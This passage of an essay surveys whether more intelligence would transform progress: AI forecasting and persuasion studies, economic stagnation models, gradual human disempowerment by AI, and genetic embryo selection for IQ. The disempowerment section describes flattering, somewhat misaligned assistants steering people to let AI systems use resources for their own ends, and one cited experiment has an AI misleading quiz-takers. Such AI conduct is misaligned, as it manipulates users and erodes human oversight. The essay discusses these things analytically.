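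Benson-Tilsen adds an exception for ordinary genetic variation. New harmful mutations keep appearing, and natural selection can remove them only so fast, so everybody carries some that make the brain work slightly worse. Removing them wouldn't necessarily have a hidden downside. People with high childhood IQ scores live longer on average, which fits this view, though their education and income probably explain part of the difference. Algernon's law is therefore a much stronger argument against smart drugs than against genetic selection, and it doesn't apply to machines.

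### Would greater intelligence achieve much more?

How much a better mind would help depends on the task. An adult who knows tic-tac-toe never loses, so a superintelligence could only draw against them. The dispute is about how many important tasks leave so little room for improvement.

MIRI argues that the human level has no special significance. Humans are a young species whose brains did not evolve for science, and they are poor even at mental arithmetic. When engineers automate a task, machines usually go on to do it far better than people. Within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules, surpassed every human player after three days of practice. MIRI expects the same in other fields, because a machine that reached human ability would still have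 its advantages in speed and memory, and could help redesign itself.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, disputed that last step in "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" (2017). He argued that intelligence is always specialized for some environment, that a brain achieves little without the culture around it, and that people with exceptional IQs mostly don't have exceptional achievements. He added that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet in Chollet's view progress has been roughly steady, because discoveries get harder and large groups are hard to coordinate.

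The philosopher Magnus Vinding makes a related argument about bottlenecks in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Vinding borrows an example from Naam, who pointed out that Intel's engineers use its newest chips to design the next ones. This self-improving system produced steady growth but no explosion. Vinding expects that even if a million times as many agents were working on better software, they would soon be waiting for hardware and electricity, and would have to expand the whole economy to supply them. In another essay, Vinding imagines everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars and power plants would work exactly as before. Many machines already reach 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency could double only once or twice more.

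These are good reasons to expect delays, but weaker evidence about the final limit. In both self-improving systems, science and Intel, the tools got better while the people stayed about as intelligent. Neither case shows what would happen if the designers became more intelligent. Vinding's efficiency figures also concern work that depends on energy. The smallpox vaccine used almost no energy, and it ended a disease that killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century.

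Chollet's later views are narrower than those in his 2017 essay. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a company that hopes to build AGI, so he evidently doesn't think human-level machines are impossible. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson quoted him as saying that AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and cannot do any job from 2022 start to finish. This claim is about the reliability of present systems, and the next ones could be different.

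The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that comparing human and machine intelligence makes sense. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that biology doesn't limit human ability, because people have always extended it with tools. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. They say that the power to change the world is what matters, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. They accept that people lose badly to machines where speed decides the result, as in chess, but they think that such tasks are few, and that in many others much of the error comes from chance and people are already close to the best possible performance. They make the testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better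 than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the claim about people with AI is true by construction, because every improvement in AI also improves the team, even if the person on it has stopped contributing. In chess, for example, a person and a program together could beat the program alone for some years after Garry Kasparov lost to a computer in 1997, but by about 2013 the person contributed nothing.

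### Games, proteins and proofs

There is a limit to how well chess can be played, and programs have shown that human champions are nowhere near it. The best programs have ratings over 3,600, while the highest human rating is 2,882. The two scales are not exactly comparable, but a gap of 700 points would mean that the person scores about 2 percent of the available points. The margins between programs are much smaller. Vinding notes that the program AlphaZero defeated Stockfish in 2017 by winning 28 of 100 games and drawing the other 72. Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, so a stronger program can't win every game against a strong one.

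Games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so they may be a poor guide to anything else. *AI is Not Normal Technology* offers protein folding as a counterexample, since accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins had stalled at about 40 percent before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. The earlier predictions also came from computer programs, so the example compares programs that people designed with one that learned from data. Still, it shows that experts can be stuck far below what is possible.

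The mathematics of 2026 is stronger evidence. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, remained unproved until an AI found a proof in November, and the problem does not resemble a speed contest. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the AI only searched faster through ideas that people might eventually have combined, which fits Keating's remark that the proof of the weaker result used many familiar ideas. But if speed can be decisive in pure mathematics, it is decisive in more tasks than they supposed.

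### Forecasting and persuasion

In 2025, AI was still clearly behind the best human forecasters, but it may since have caught up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. One of these systems, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly higher than the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and that the questions looked only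 about four months ahead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated, and it has extrapolated from them since. Teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction specifically mentions teams, so this test doesn't refute it. The experts whom Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* consulted in November thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at questions such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

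Whether AI will forecast far better than people depends on how much of the future anyone can predict. Dominus (2026) checked 527 human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none clearly beat the market prices they saw. The prices may be close to the limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or the forecasters may all be relying on them. Good Judgment points out that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, argues that AI systems can still improve because some of their faults are easy to fix, such as failing to read certain web pages. So far AI forecasts about as well as people, but not much better. Another year or two should show whether it has reached a limit or will keep improving past the human level, as it did in Go.

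AI can make forecasts faster and cheaper even when it doesn't make them more accurate, and measures of accuracy don't capture that advantage. According to Hindustan Times, a prediction from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one AI company's takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. At that price, a government could afford a forecast for every option it was considering.

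The evidence on persuasion is thinner and comes from older models. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew some personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64 percent of the debates that had a clear winner. But participants lost nothing by changing their opinions, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests. An experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) comes closer to testing that prediction. Participants took a quiz for money while either an AI model or a person who could earn a bonus tried to steer them toward right or wrong answers. The AI was more persuasive in both directions, and participants it misled earned less.

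That result counts only a little against Narayanan and Kapoor. The participants lost small sums on questions they knew little about, and the human persuaders were ordinary people, whereas the prediction concerns trained ones. Talking someone out of their savings is much harder, and the right comparison for that would be professional swindlers.

### Work that nobody can check quickly

Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more weight on AI's potential. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think people and organizations will set the pace of change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They see such delays as a problem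 to work on, perhaps by replacing some trials with simulations, and criticize people who treat them as settling the argument.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the 2025 essay, argued that such limits would soon be out of date. The group, which forecasts AI progress, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to invalidate any list of things it can't do. That would require AI to do research whose value can't be checked quickly, the way a chess game or a computer-verified proof can. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers without hesitation. They plan to repeat the test as new models come out.

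## Would humanity stagnate if its intellect stayed as it is?

If human intellect stays as it is, humanity could stagnate in absolute or relative terms. Absolute stagnation means that knowledge and living standards stop rising. Relative stagnation means that people keep learning and getting richer, but AI advances so much faster that it takes over most of the work and decisions. Avoiding both could be difficult, because AI, the most likely cure for absolute stagnation, is also the most likely cause of relative stagnation.

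### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The main evidence that progress could fade comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) treats economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity grows somewhat more slowly now than it did then. Growth per researcher has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. By 2014, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research on crops, cancer and heart disease mostly shows the same decline, although cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s.

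An "idea" in this work means an improvement of a fixed percentage. A discovery that raises someone's income from $1,000 to $1,010 counts the same as one that raises it from $100,000 to $101,000. Researchers could therefore be making as many discoveries as ever and still look less productive. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper.

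In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tracked the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that firms now produce more patents for a given amount of research. Firms whose patenting grows faster also raise their productivity faster, about as reliably as before. The part of firms' growth unrelated to their patents has declined. Patents are an imperfect measure, since a firm can patent smaller inventions. But if the cause of the decline lies outside research, smarter researchers would help less. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests, for example, that ideas have become harder to sell.

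In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones proposed an explanation that has more to do with the human mind. Someone who wants to extend a science must first learn it, and each generation has more to learn. People can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for original work, or specialize, which means they need a team to cover what they don't know. In an earlier version of the paper (2005), Jones derived six predictions from this idea and found that data on individual inventors agreed with all of them. He also found that the age at which people made Nobel-level discoveries and great inventions rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

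If Jones is right, people who learned faster or stayed healthy for longer would have more time for research at the frontier. But the burden doesn't have to grow with every discovery, because new theories often replace old ones, and a student today can learn calculus without reading Newton. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes Jones's explanation and suggests that badly designed scientific institutions may be wasting the extra money. It concedes that something is getting harder and that nobody is sure what.

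### A model of the slowdown

Economists often describe the pattern with a short equation:

dA/dt = aSA^(1−b)

Here A is the stock of knowledge, measured by how productive it makes people, S is research effort, a is a constant, and b is a positive number that sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, aS/A^b, so the same effort produces slower growth as knowledge accumulates. Bloom and colleagues estimate b at 3.4 for the US economy but only 0.2 for computer chips.

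If research effort stays fixed and growth starts at a rate g, the equation implies that growth falls to g/(1 + bgt) after t years. The table compares fixed effort with effort that doubles once, today, assuming a starting growth rate of 1 percent and b = 3.

| Years from now | Growth, fixed effort | Knowledge, fixed effort | Growth, doubled effort | Knowledge, doubled effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
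| 0 | 1% | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 0.40% | 1.36 | 0.50% | 1.59 |
| 100 | 0.25% | 1.59 | 0.29% | 1.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 3.14 | 0.03% | 3.94 |

Doubling the research effort makes the same history unfold twice as fast, because knowledge in this model depends only on the total amount of research done. After 50 years, the doubled effort has produced what the original effort would have produced in 100. Growth falls back to 1 percent within 17 years and then keeps fading toward zero. Knowledge ends up about 26 percent higher than it otherwise would have, but its long-run growth rate is no higher.

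A single round of human enhancement would have the same effect if all it did was make each researcher as productive as several of today's. The gain could be large, since exceptional researchers in some fields can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher William MacAskill co-wrote. But even a hundredfold increase in effective research would eventually leave knowledge only about 4.6 times higher than without it, and growth would still fade.

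Steady growth requires research effort to keep growing, and the growth rate of knowledge then settles at the growth rate of effort divided by b. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the US must double its research effort every 13 years to sustain its usual growth, or increase it roughly 200-fold in a century. In the past, the increase came from growing populations, longer education and the entry of women and of more countries into science. Those sources will run out, since a country can't educate more than all of its people. Enhancement could replace them only if it kept producing further gains, and the researcher Kaarel Hänni argues that human self-improvement could continue without end. For Engelbart's loop to sustain growth in this model with b at 3, every 1 percent gain in knowledge would have to make research about 3 percent more effective.

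These numbers come from a period when research effort was always rising, so nobody has observed what happens when it stays fixed. Enhanced people might also change b by finding kinds of ideas that present researchers miss. Growth has sped up over thousands of years, and *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* takes this as a sign that people usually get better at finding ideas faster than the ideas get harder to find. The model is consistent with that history because both the number of people and the quality of their tools increased, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep increasing.

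### Falling population and permanent stagnation

Research effort could even fall if the population shrinks. Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, notes that women in rich countries have about 1.7 children on average, while a stable population needs slightly more than two. In his version of the same kind of model, if the world's population shrank by 1 percent a year, living standards would level off at 60 to 90 percent above today's while the number of people fell toward zero.

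This is because a population shrinking at that rate will do only as much research in its entire future as today's population would do in 100 years. With b at 3, that much research would raise knowledge by 59 percent, as in the table. If the population instead stayed constant, living standards would rise forever, but ever more slowly. A tenfold increase in knowledge would take about 33,000 years.

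Nick Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential risk. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), he lists it with human extinction and two kinds of failure that occur during or after great technological success. Humanity stagnates permanently, in his sense, if it survives but never reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum possible. Bostrom considers this a catastrophe, even if the people alive are comfortable, because humanity loses everything it might have achieved. A delay of 33,000 years in reaching maturity would be far less serious by this standard, as long as humanity survived it.

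In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill doubts that waiting would be safe, because humanity could get stuck with technology advanced enough to cause a catastrophe but not to prevent one. A civilization that had stopped at the technology of the 1920s, for example, would have had to keep burning fossil fuels. People today could engineer a pandemic but might not be able to stop it. If the risk of such a catastrophe were one in 1,000 each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 1,000 years would be about 63 percent. MacAskill also thinks stagnation might end by itself, since a single culture that had more children or valued science more could restart growth. That would be less likely if the whole world shared one culture.

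He and his co-author expect AI to remove the shortage of researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. AI research effort, measured by how many human researchers would be needed to match it, could grow at least 25-fold a year if the trends of early 2025 continued. If AI began by doing as much research as people, it would do about 96 percent of all research after one year and 99.8 percent after two, even though people would be doing slightly more than before. People would have less time to decide what to do with the results. If a century of technology arrived in ten years, it would be as though everyone were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

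### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025), a machine-learning conference paper, that people could lose their influence without any sudden takeover, a process they call gradual disempowerment. Companies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a movement that ruins its followers tends to shrink.

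AI could weaken each of these ties. A company that replaces its staff with AI can undercut one that doesn't. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, as already happens in some countries funded by oil. AI systems could produce most news, art and argument, and increasingly address one another. Losses in one area would make losses in the others harder to resist, since people without jobs have less money for politics and people who get all their information from AI may not notice what they are losing. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the risk would remain even if researchers solved alignment.

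*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, replies that people who lost their wages would still own things. If AI systems own nothing, everything they earn goes to their owners, and governments can tax it. Since most people own little capital, a small group would more likely end up with nearly all the power. That group could ask truthful AI advisers whether it was about to lose control, and would be small enough to agree on how to prevent that. The author guesses that with alignment solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

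This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it offers little comfort to people without capital. The critique also describes a version of the argument that its author finds more convincing. In it, some 20 AI companies compete for customers who prefer flattering assistants to honest ones. People adopt beliefs that excuse letting AI systems use resources for the systems' own ends, and those who object invest less in AI and fall behind. This version requires AI that is somewhat misaligned, but not AI that seeks power.

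Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also notice what is happening to them, and they organize, protest and pass laws. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology itself does. His evidence is loose historical parallels, but he is right that the scenarios leave out resistance. Resistance would probably work best early on, because strikes give workers no leverage once nobody needs their work.

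Losing influence might also be less bad than it seems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper (2025), compares humanity to the aristocracy, whose loss of power during the industrial revolution few people now regret. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, whose lives clearly mattered. The comparison works only if the lives of AI systems matter too, or if people would still do well without power.

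### Early signs in mathematics

AI has started solving problems that defeated mathematicians for generations, though mathematicians are no less able than they were two years ago. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) asked graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) how they were reacting. The survey ran from September 17 to October 8, 2026, and drew 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the US. About 85 percent of respondents were graduate students.

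In The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*, 69.9 percent of respondents said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics in "the last couple of months", while 9 percent had become more likely to. Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* reports that 76.3 percent expected AI to make it harder to get a post leading to a permanent professorship, and 76.5 percent felt less motivated to do research.

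The researchers call the survey an informal temperature check. They distributed it through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. The main question recorded whether respondents had become more or less likely to stay, but not by how much, and those who said they were less likely to stay may not actually leave. Almost all the answers came in before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of new results, so opinions may have changed since.

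Some comments describe pressures much like those in the gradual disempowerment argument. One respondent imagined a university administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use and a postdoc at $40,000 a year. Another was less worried about getting a permanent job than about what use they would be in it five or ten years later. The mood seemed more hopeful in July. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians, from incoming graduate students to prominent professors, at a conference that month. Many were optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future, and said solving problems is only one reason to do mathematics. The interviews took place before the largest results of the autumn.

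### Does human potential need greater intellect?

People can live good lives without becoming smarter, and existing knowledge could still improve their lives a great deal. Average income worldwide is around a quarter of the American average after adjusting for prices. Closing that gap would raise living standards far more than the century of slowing growth shown in the table.

H.F., writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2024, asked why people can't accept the human condition as it was. In the future H.F. described, nobody builds AGI or alters human nature, and for more than 10,000 years everyone grows up, ages and dies within about a century. After other users responded, H.F. decided that stopping technology permanently wasn't realistic, but that doesn't settle whether people should want such a future.

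In "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" (2008), Bostrom argues that becoming posthuman could be very good for a person. He defines a posthuman as someone whose healthy lifespan, cognition or emotional capacity greatly exceeds anything present humans can reach without new technology. People already value health, understanding and the ability to enjoy music, and they rarely think they have too much of any of them. It would be a strange coincidence if the best amount were the most a human body allows. He also asks readers to imagine changing gradually, understanding and enjoying a little more at each step while keeping their memories, much as a child does while growing up. People may be unable to imagine what posthumans would enjoy, just as a chimpanzee can't imagine what it would gain from being human.

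The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he distinguishes what an activity produces from what people value in doing it. A marathon is a poor way to travel 26 miles, but spectators care about it because they can imagine themselves running. They would have much less reason to care about a runner with a radically altered body who finished in a few minutes. If people want only the result, they can usually get it from an external tool. Agar also worries that someone whose mind had changed greatly might lose interest in the people, work and memories that made up their life, as adults lose interest in what absorbed them as toddlers.

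Bostrom can reply that few adults wish they had stayed toddlers. The comparison doesn't quite answer Agar's worry, because a toddler, unlike an adult with a marriage and a career, has not yet built a life that growing up could take away. How much this difference matters probably depends on the speed and size of the change, and on whether friends and family change too.

The mathematicians' experience supports Agar's distinction, since many of them value finding a proof as well as having one. It also shows that people can lose some of what they value without being enhanced, because AI has made many young mathematicians less motivated. Chess is a more hopeful case, because people still play it and follow human champions decades after computers surpassed the best players. But chess players, unlike mathematicians, never had to convince funding agencies that their work was needed.

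## How far could genetic selection and editing raise intelligence?

Genes are an obvious place to look for ways to raise intelligence, because twin studies attribute at least half of the differences in adult IQ to genetic differences. Parents can already buy a weak form of germline engineering, which means selecting or editing the genes of embryos, eggs or sperm. Some advocates think later forms could produce people more capable than anyone who has ever lived.

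### How a polygenic score works

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them by tiny amounts. To find them, researchers read the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people at between half a million and a million places where it commonly varies, and check at each place whether people with one variant do slightly better on cognitive tests than people with the other. A person's polygenic score is the sum of the variants' estimated effects, each multiplied by the number of copies the person carries (none, one or two).

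The usual measure of a polygenic score's accuracy is R², the share of the differences between people that the score accounts for. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used an intelligence score with an R² of 4.3 percent. The best scores have since passed 10 percent.

People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a variant in a polygenic score is usually a marker near the real cause rather than the cause itself. Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues (2024) explain in *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* that most of the underlying studies used people of European ancestry, and that the scores are less accurate for everyone else, particularly people of African ancestry. One reason is that a marker and a cause that are usually inherited together in one population may not be in another.

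Scores also predict differences between siblings less accurately than differences between unrelated people. Suppose that parents with certain variants tend to be richer and to live near better schools. Their children will inherit the variants and also do better at school, so the score will include effects of money and schools as if they were effects of the variants. Siblings share their parents' income and neighborhood, so this part of the score doesn't help predict differences between them. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, measured the drop in British twins. Among unrelated adults, a difference of one standard deviation in the score went with a difference of 0.30 standard deviations in general cognitive ability. Within pairs of non-identical twins, the figure was 0.15. For height,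 it fell much less, from 0.61 to 0.53.

The size of the drop is uncertain. The twin estimate for adults has a wide margin of error, and one commercial score lost only about an eighth of its strength among siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The sibling figure is the relevant one for choosing between embryos, because embryos from the same couple are siblings.

### What choosing among embryos can gain

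In IVF, doctors collect eggs from a woman, fertilize them and let the embryos grow for several days. A laboratory can then remove a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and compute a score. Three numbers determine the expected gain from picking the highest-scoring embryo instead of a random one.

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If a score explains a share R² of the variance, its predictions have a standard deviation of 15 × √R² across the population. Siblings vary less than strangers. Each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, which leaves half the population's genetic variance among the children of one couple, so R² becomes R²/2. Finally, the best of several random draws lies some distance above the average. For draws from a bell curve, that distance is 1.16 standard deviations with five draws, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. Calling this number m gives

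gain = 15 × m × √(R²/2)

With ten embryos and an R² of 0.12, the gain is 15 × 1.54 × 0.245, or about 5.7 IQ points. The table shows other cases.

| R² | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 12% | 4.3 | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Each additional embryo adds less to the gain in intelligence, because it is less likely to be better than the best of the earlier ones. Selecting from 100 embryos instead of 10 raises the gain by only 63 percent.

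Published estimates differ mostly because researchers assume different values of R². Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos, assuming geneticists could one day read the whole genetic contribution. Karavani and colleagues simulated embryos from the genomes of 919 young Greek men and, using the scores available in 2019, found a gain of about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the upper limit for ten embryos at about 9 points if scores keep relying on common variants.

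The largest recent claim comes from the startup Nucleus Genomics, which announced in September 2026 that its new model could "optimize" embryos for 14 IQ points. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), that is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who didn't test would get an average embryo, so the gain from choosing the best one is half as much, about 7 points.

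The formula gives a gain of seven points for an R² of 19 percent, the figure Nucleus reports for siblings. But Nucleus reached that figure after correcting for the unreliability of the Biobank's reasoning test, which has 13 questions and takes two minutes. The correction is reasonable in principle, since parents care about a child's ability rather than the score on a short test, but it depends on a good estimate of the test's reliability. If the reliability is about 0.6, the uncorrected R² is between 11 and 12 percent and the gain is about 5.5 points.

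### Why most couples would gain less

The formula assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a child, but often it fails to implant or the pregnancy miscarries, so parents may end up with their second or third choice. Branwen modeled these losses for two groups of IVF patients, using the scores available in 2016, and the gain fell from about 3 points to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other. The scores have since improved, but embryos are still lost in these ways. A typical cycle yields about five usable embryos, and fewer for older women. Karavani and colleagues cite a study that found the wrong number of chromosomes in 35 percent of embryos from women aged 35 and 60 percent of those from women aged 40.

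People also tend to have children with partners of similar ability, which leaves less variation among their embryos. Parents who test their embryos will probably care about more than intelligence. Selecting equally for four unrelated traits halves the gain in each, because the embryo with the best IQ score is rarely the one with the lowest risk of diabetes.

A couple who used one of the better genetic scores to choose among five embryos might reasonably expect a gain of two or three IQ points. If every child gained three points, the share of people with IQs above 145 would nearly double. But IVF accounts for only about one in 40 American births, and few of those parents select for intelligence.

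A couple cannot count on getting the average gain. Karavani and colleagues considered a favorable case in which average parents use a genetic score better than any available in 2019 to choose the best of ten embryos. The child's expected IQ is 106, but 95 percent of outcomes fall between 88 and 125, and the chance of an IQ below 100 is about one in four. They also tested their method on height in 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the average sibling in five.

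### Choosing chromosomes and breeding in a dish

Embryo selection is weak largely because it chooses among whole embryos. Each has 23 chromosomes from each parent, and the good and bad ones mostly cancel out. Chromosome selection would instead take the better chromosome from each of the mother's 23 pairs and each of the father's. With pairs of equal size and a genetic score that explains 12 percent of the variance, each choice would add only about 0.43 IQ points on average, but all 46 would add about 20. That is more than three times the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos with the same score. However, reading the DNA of a sperm or egg normally destroys it, and nobody has built a viable human embryo from individually chosen chromosomes.

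Iterated embryo selection would select embryos over several generations without waiting for anyone to grow up. A laboratory would pick the highest-scoring embryos, grow stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. It would implant only an embryo from the last round. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the idea in its current form to Carl Shulman in 2009. Shulman and Bostrom later estimated that five rounds of picking the best of ten might raise IQ by up to 65 points, again assuming a nearly perfect score. A real score would lose accuracy with each round, because reshuffling the DNA separates some markers from the variants they stand for. Branwen guesses that the first such embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million. At that price, laboratories could not repeat the process for each couple,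 so the children might be unrelated to the people raising them.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* describes a way to repeat genetic selection without embryos. It relies on meiosis, the cell division that shuffles a person's chromosomes to make eggs and sperm. If researchers learned to trigger meiosis in cells that keep growing in a dish, they could repeatedly shuffle chromosomes, select cells and combine them. Benson-Tilsen estimates very roughly that this would take a few months and cost $100,000.

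Editing changes variants directly, with a tool such as CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place. According to Branwen's notes on *Embryo editing*, some variants appeared to add about half an IQ point, so a single edit could match what embryo selection achieved in practice with the scores of 2016. But the largest estimates usually shrink in larger studies, and most variants have far smaller effects. At a tenth of a point each, gaining 50 points would take 500 edits. Each edit also has to change the variant that causes the difference, because changing a marker has no effect, and in most cases nobody knows which variant is the cause. Every cut can also damage the DNA. He Jiankui tried to change a single gene in human embryos in China in 2018, and the twins were born with mutations that nobody had studied in people.

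A laboratory can make a few edits in an ordinary embryo. Making hundreds of edits, selecting repeatedly or choosing individual chromosomes would probably require growing cells in a dish and then turning one into a working egg, sperm or embryo. Benson-Tilsen calls this last step the main bottleneck. Such a cell could fail even if its DNA sequence were perfect, because chemical marks on the DNA control which genes are active. For roughly a hundred genes, a child needs the mother's copy switched on and the father's switched off, or the reverse. The body sets these marks while it makes eggs and sperm. Errors in the marks can kill an embryo or cause disorders such as Angelman syndrome, which severely impairs learning and speech.

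Japanese researchers produced mouse eggs entirely in a dish in 2016 and got healthy pups from them, although only a few percent of the embryos survived. Human eggs have been harder to make. In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and fertilized them. Most of the embryos stopped growing within days, and they had abnormal chromosomes. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports that Conception, a company backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, is trying to turn blood cells into eggs. Benson-Tilsen suggests avoiding part of the problem by using chromosomes from natural eggs and sperm, which already have the right marks. Branwen is wary of predicting any date, and notes that people once expected human cloning to have arrived long ago.

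### From ten standard deviations to 50 points

Benson-Tilsen aims for people seven standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 205. He thinks making AGI safe requires solving philosophical problems that nobody alive could solve in the few decades available. He would stop at seven because going further adds risk.

He estimates what selection could do from a published score that explains more than 12 percent of the variance in IQ. The score's correlation with IQ is the square root of 0.12, about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third. Raising a child's score by ten standard deviations should therefore raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

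Raising the score by ten standard deviations requires a surprisingly small change in the genome. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect the score equally and that the good version of each is present on half of all chromosomes. An average person then has 10,000 of the 20,000 possible good copies, and someone ten standard deviations higher has about 10,700. Natural reproduction never produces such a person because it passes on copies at random, but a laboratory that could choose them would need to add only about 700 of the 10,000 good copies that an average person lacks.

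A gain of 50 points would fall well short of the target of 205. A child of average parents would have an expected IQ of 150, and about 3.5 million people alive today exceed that if IQ scores follow the bell curve. Reaching 205 would take about 20 standard deviations of selection with the same genetic score, or ten with a score that explained half the variance in IQ. If the original score's effect is half as large between siblings, as Lin and colleagues found, ten standard deviations of selection would add about 25 points rather than 50.

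### Can the arithmetic hold that far out?

The calculation assumes that each variant adds the same amount regardless of which others a person carries. If a child had all 20,000 good copies in the example, the same arithmetic would predict an IQ above 800, which is meaningless. At some point the effects must shrink or reverse. For example, several variants might each raise the level of the same brain chemical, so that the first few helped and the rest did harm.

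Lin and colleagues looked for such bending and found none, but they had only about 2,200 unrelated people at a typical age. About three of them would have scored more than three standard deviations above the mean, and none would have been close to ten standard deviations above it. People with IQs of 150 already exist, but they provide little evidence about scores that high, because on average they are only about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on a score like this one. Most of their advantage comes from variants the score misses, from upbringing and from chance. A child who scored ten standard deviations above the mean would have a genome unlike anyone else's, even though other people have reached the same IQ.

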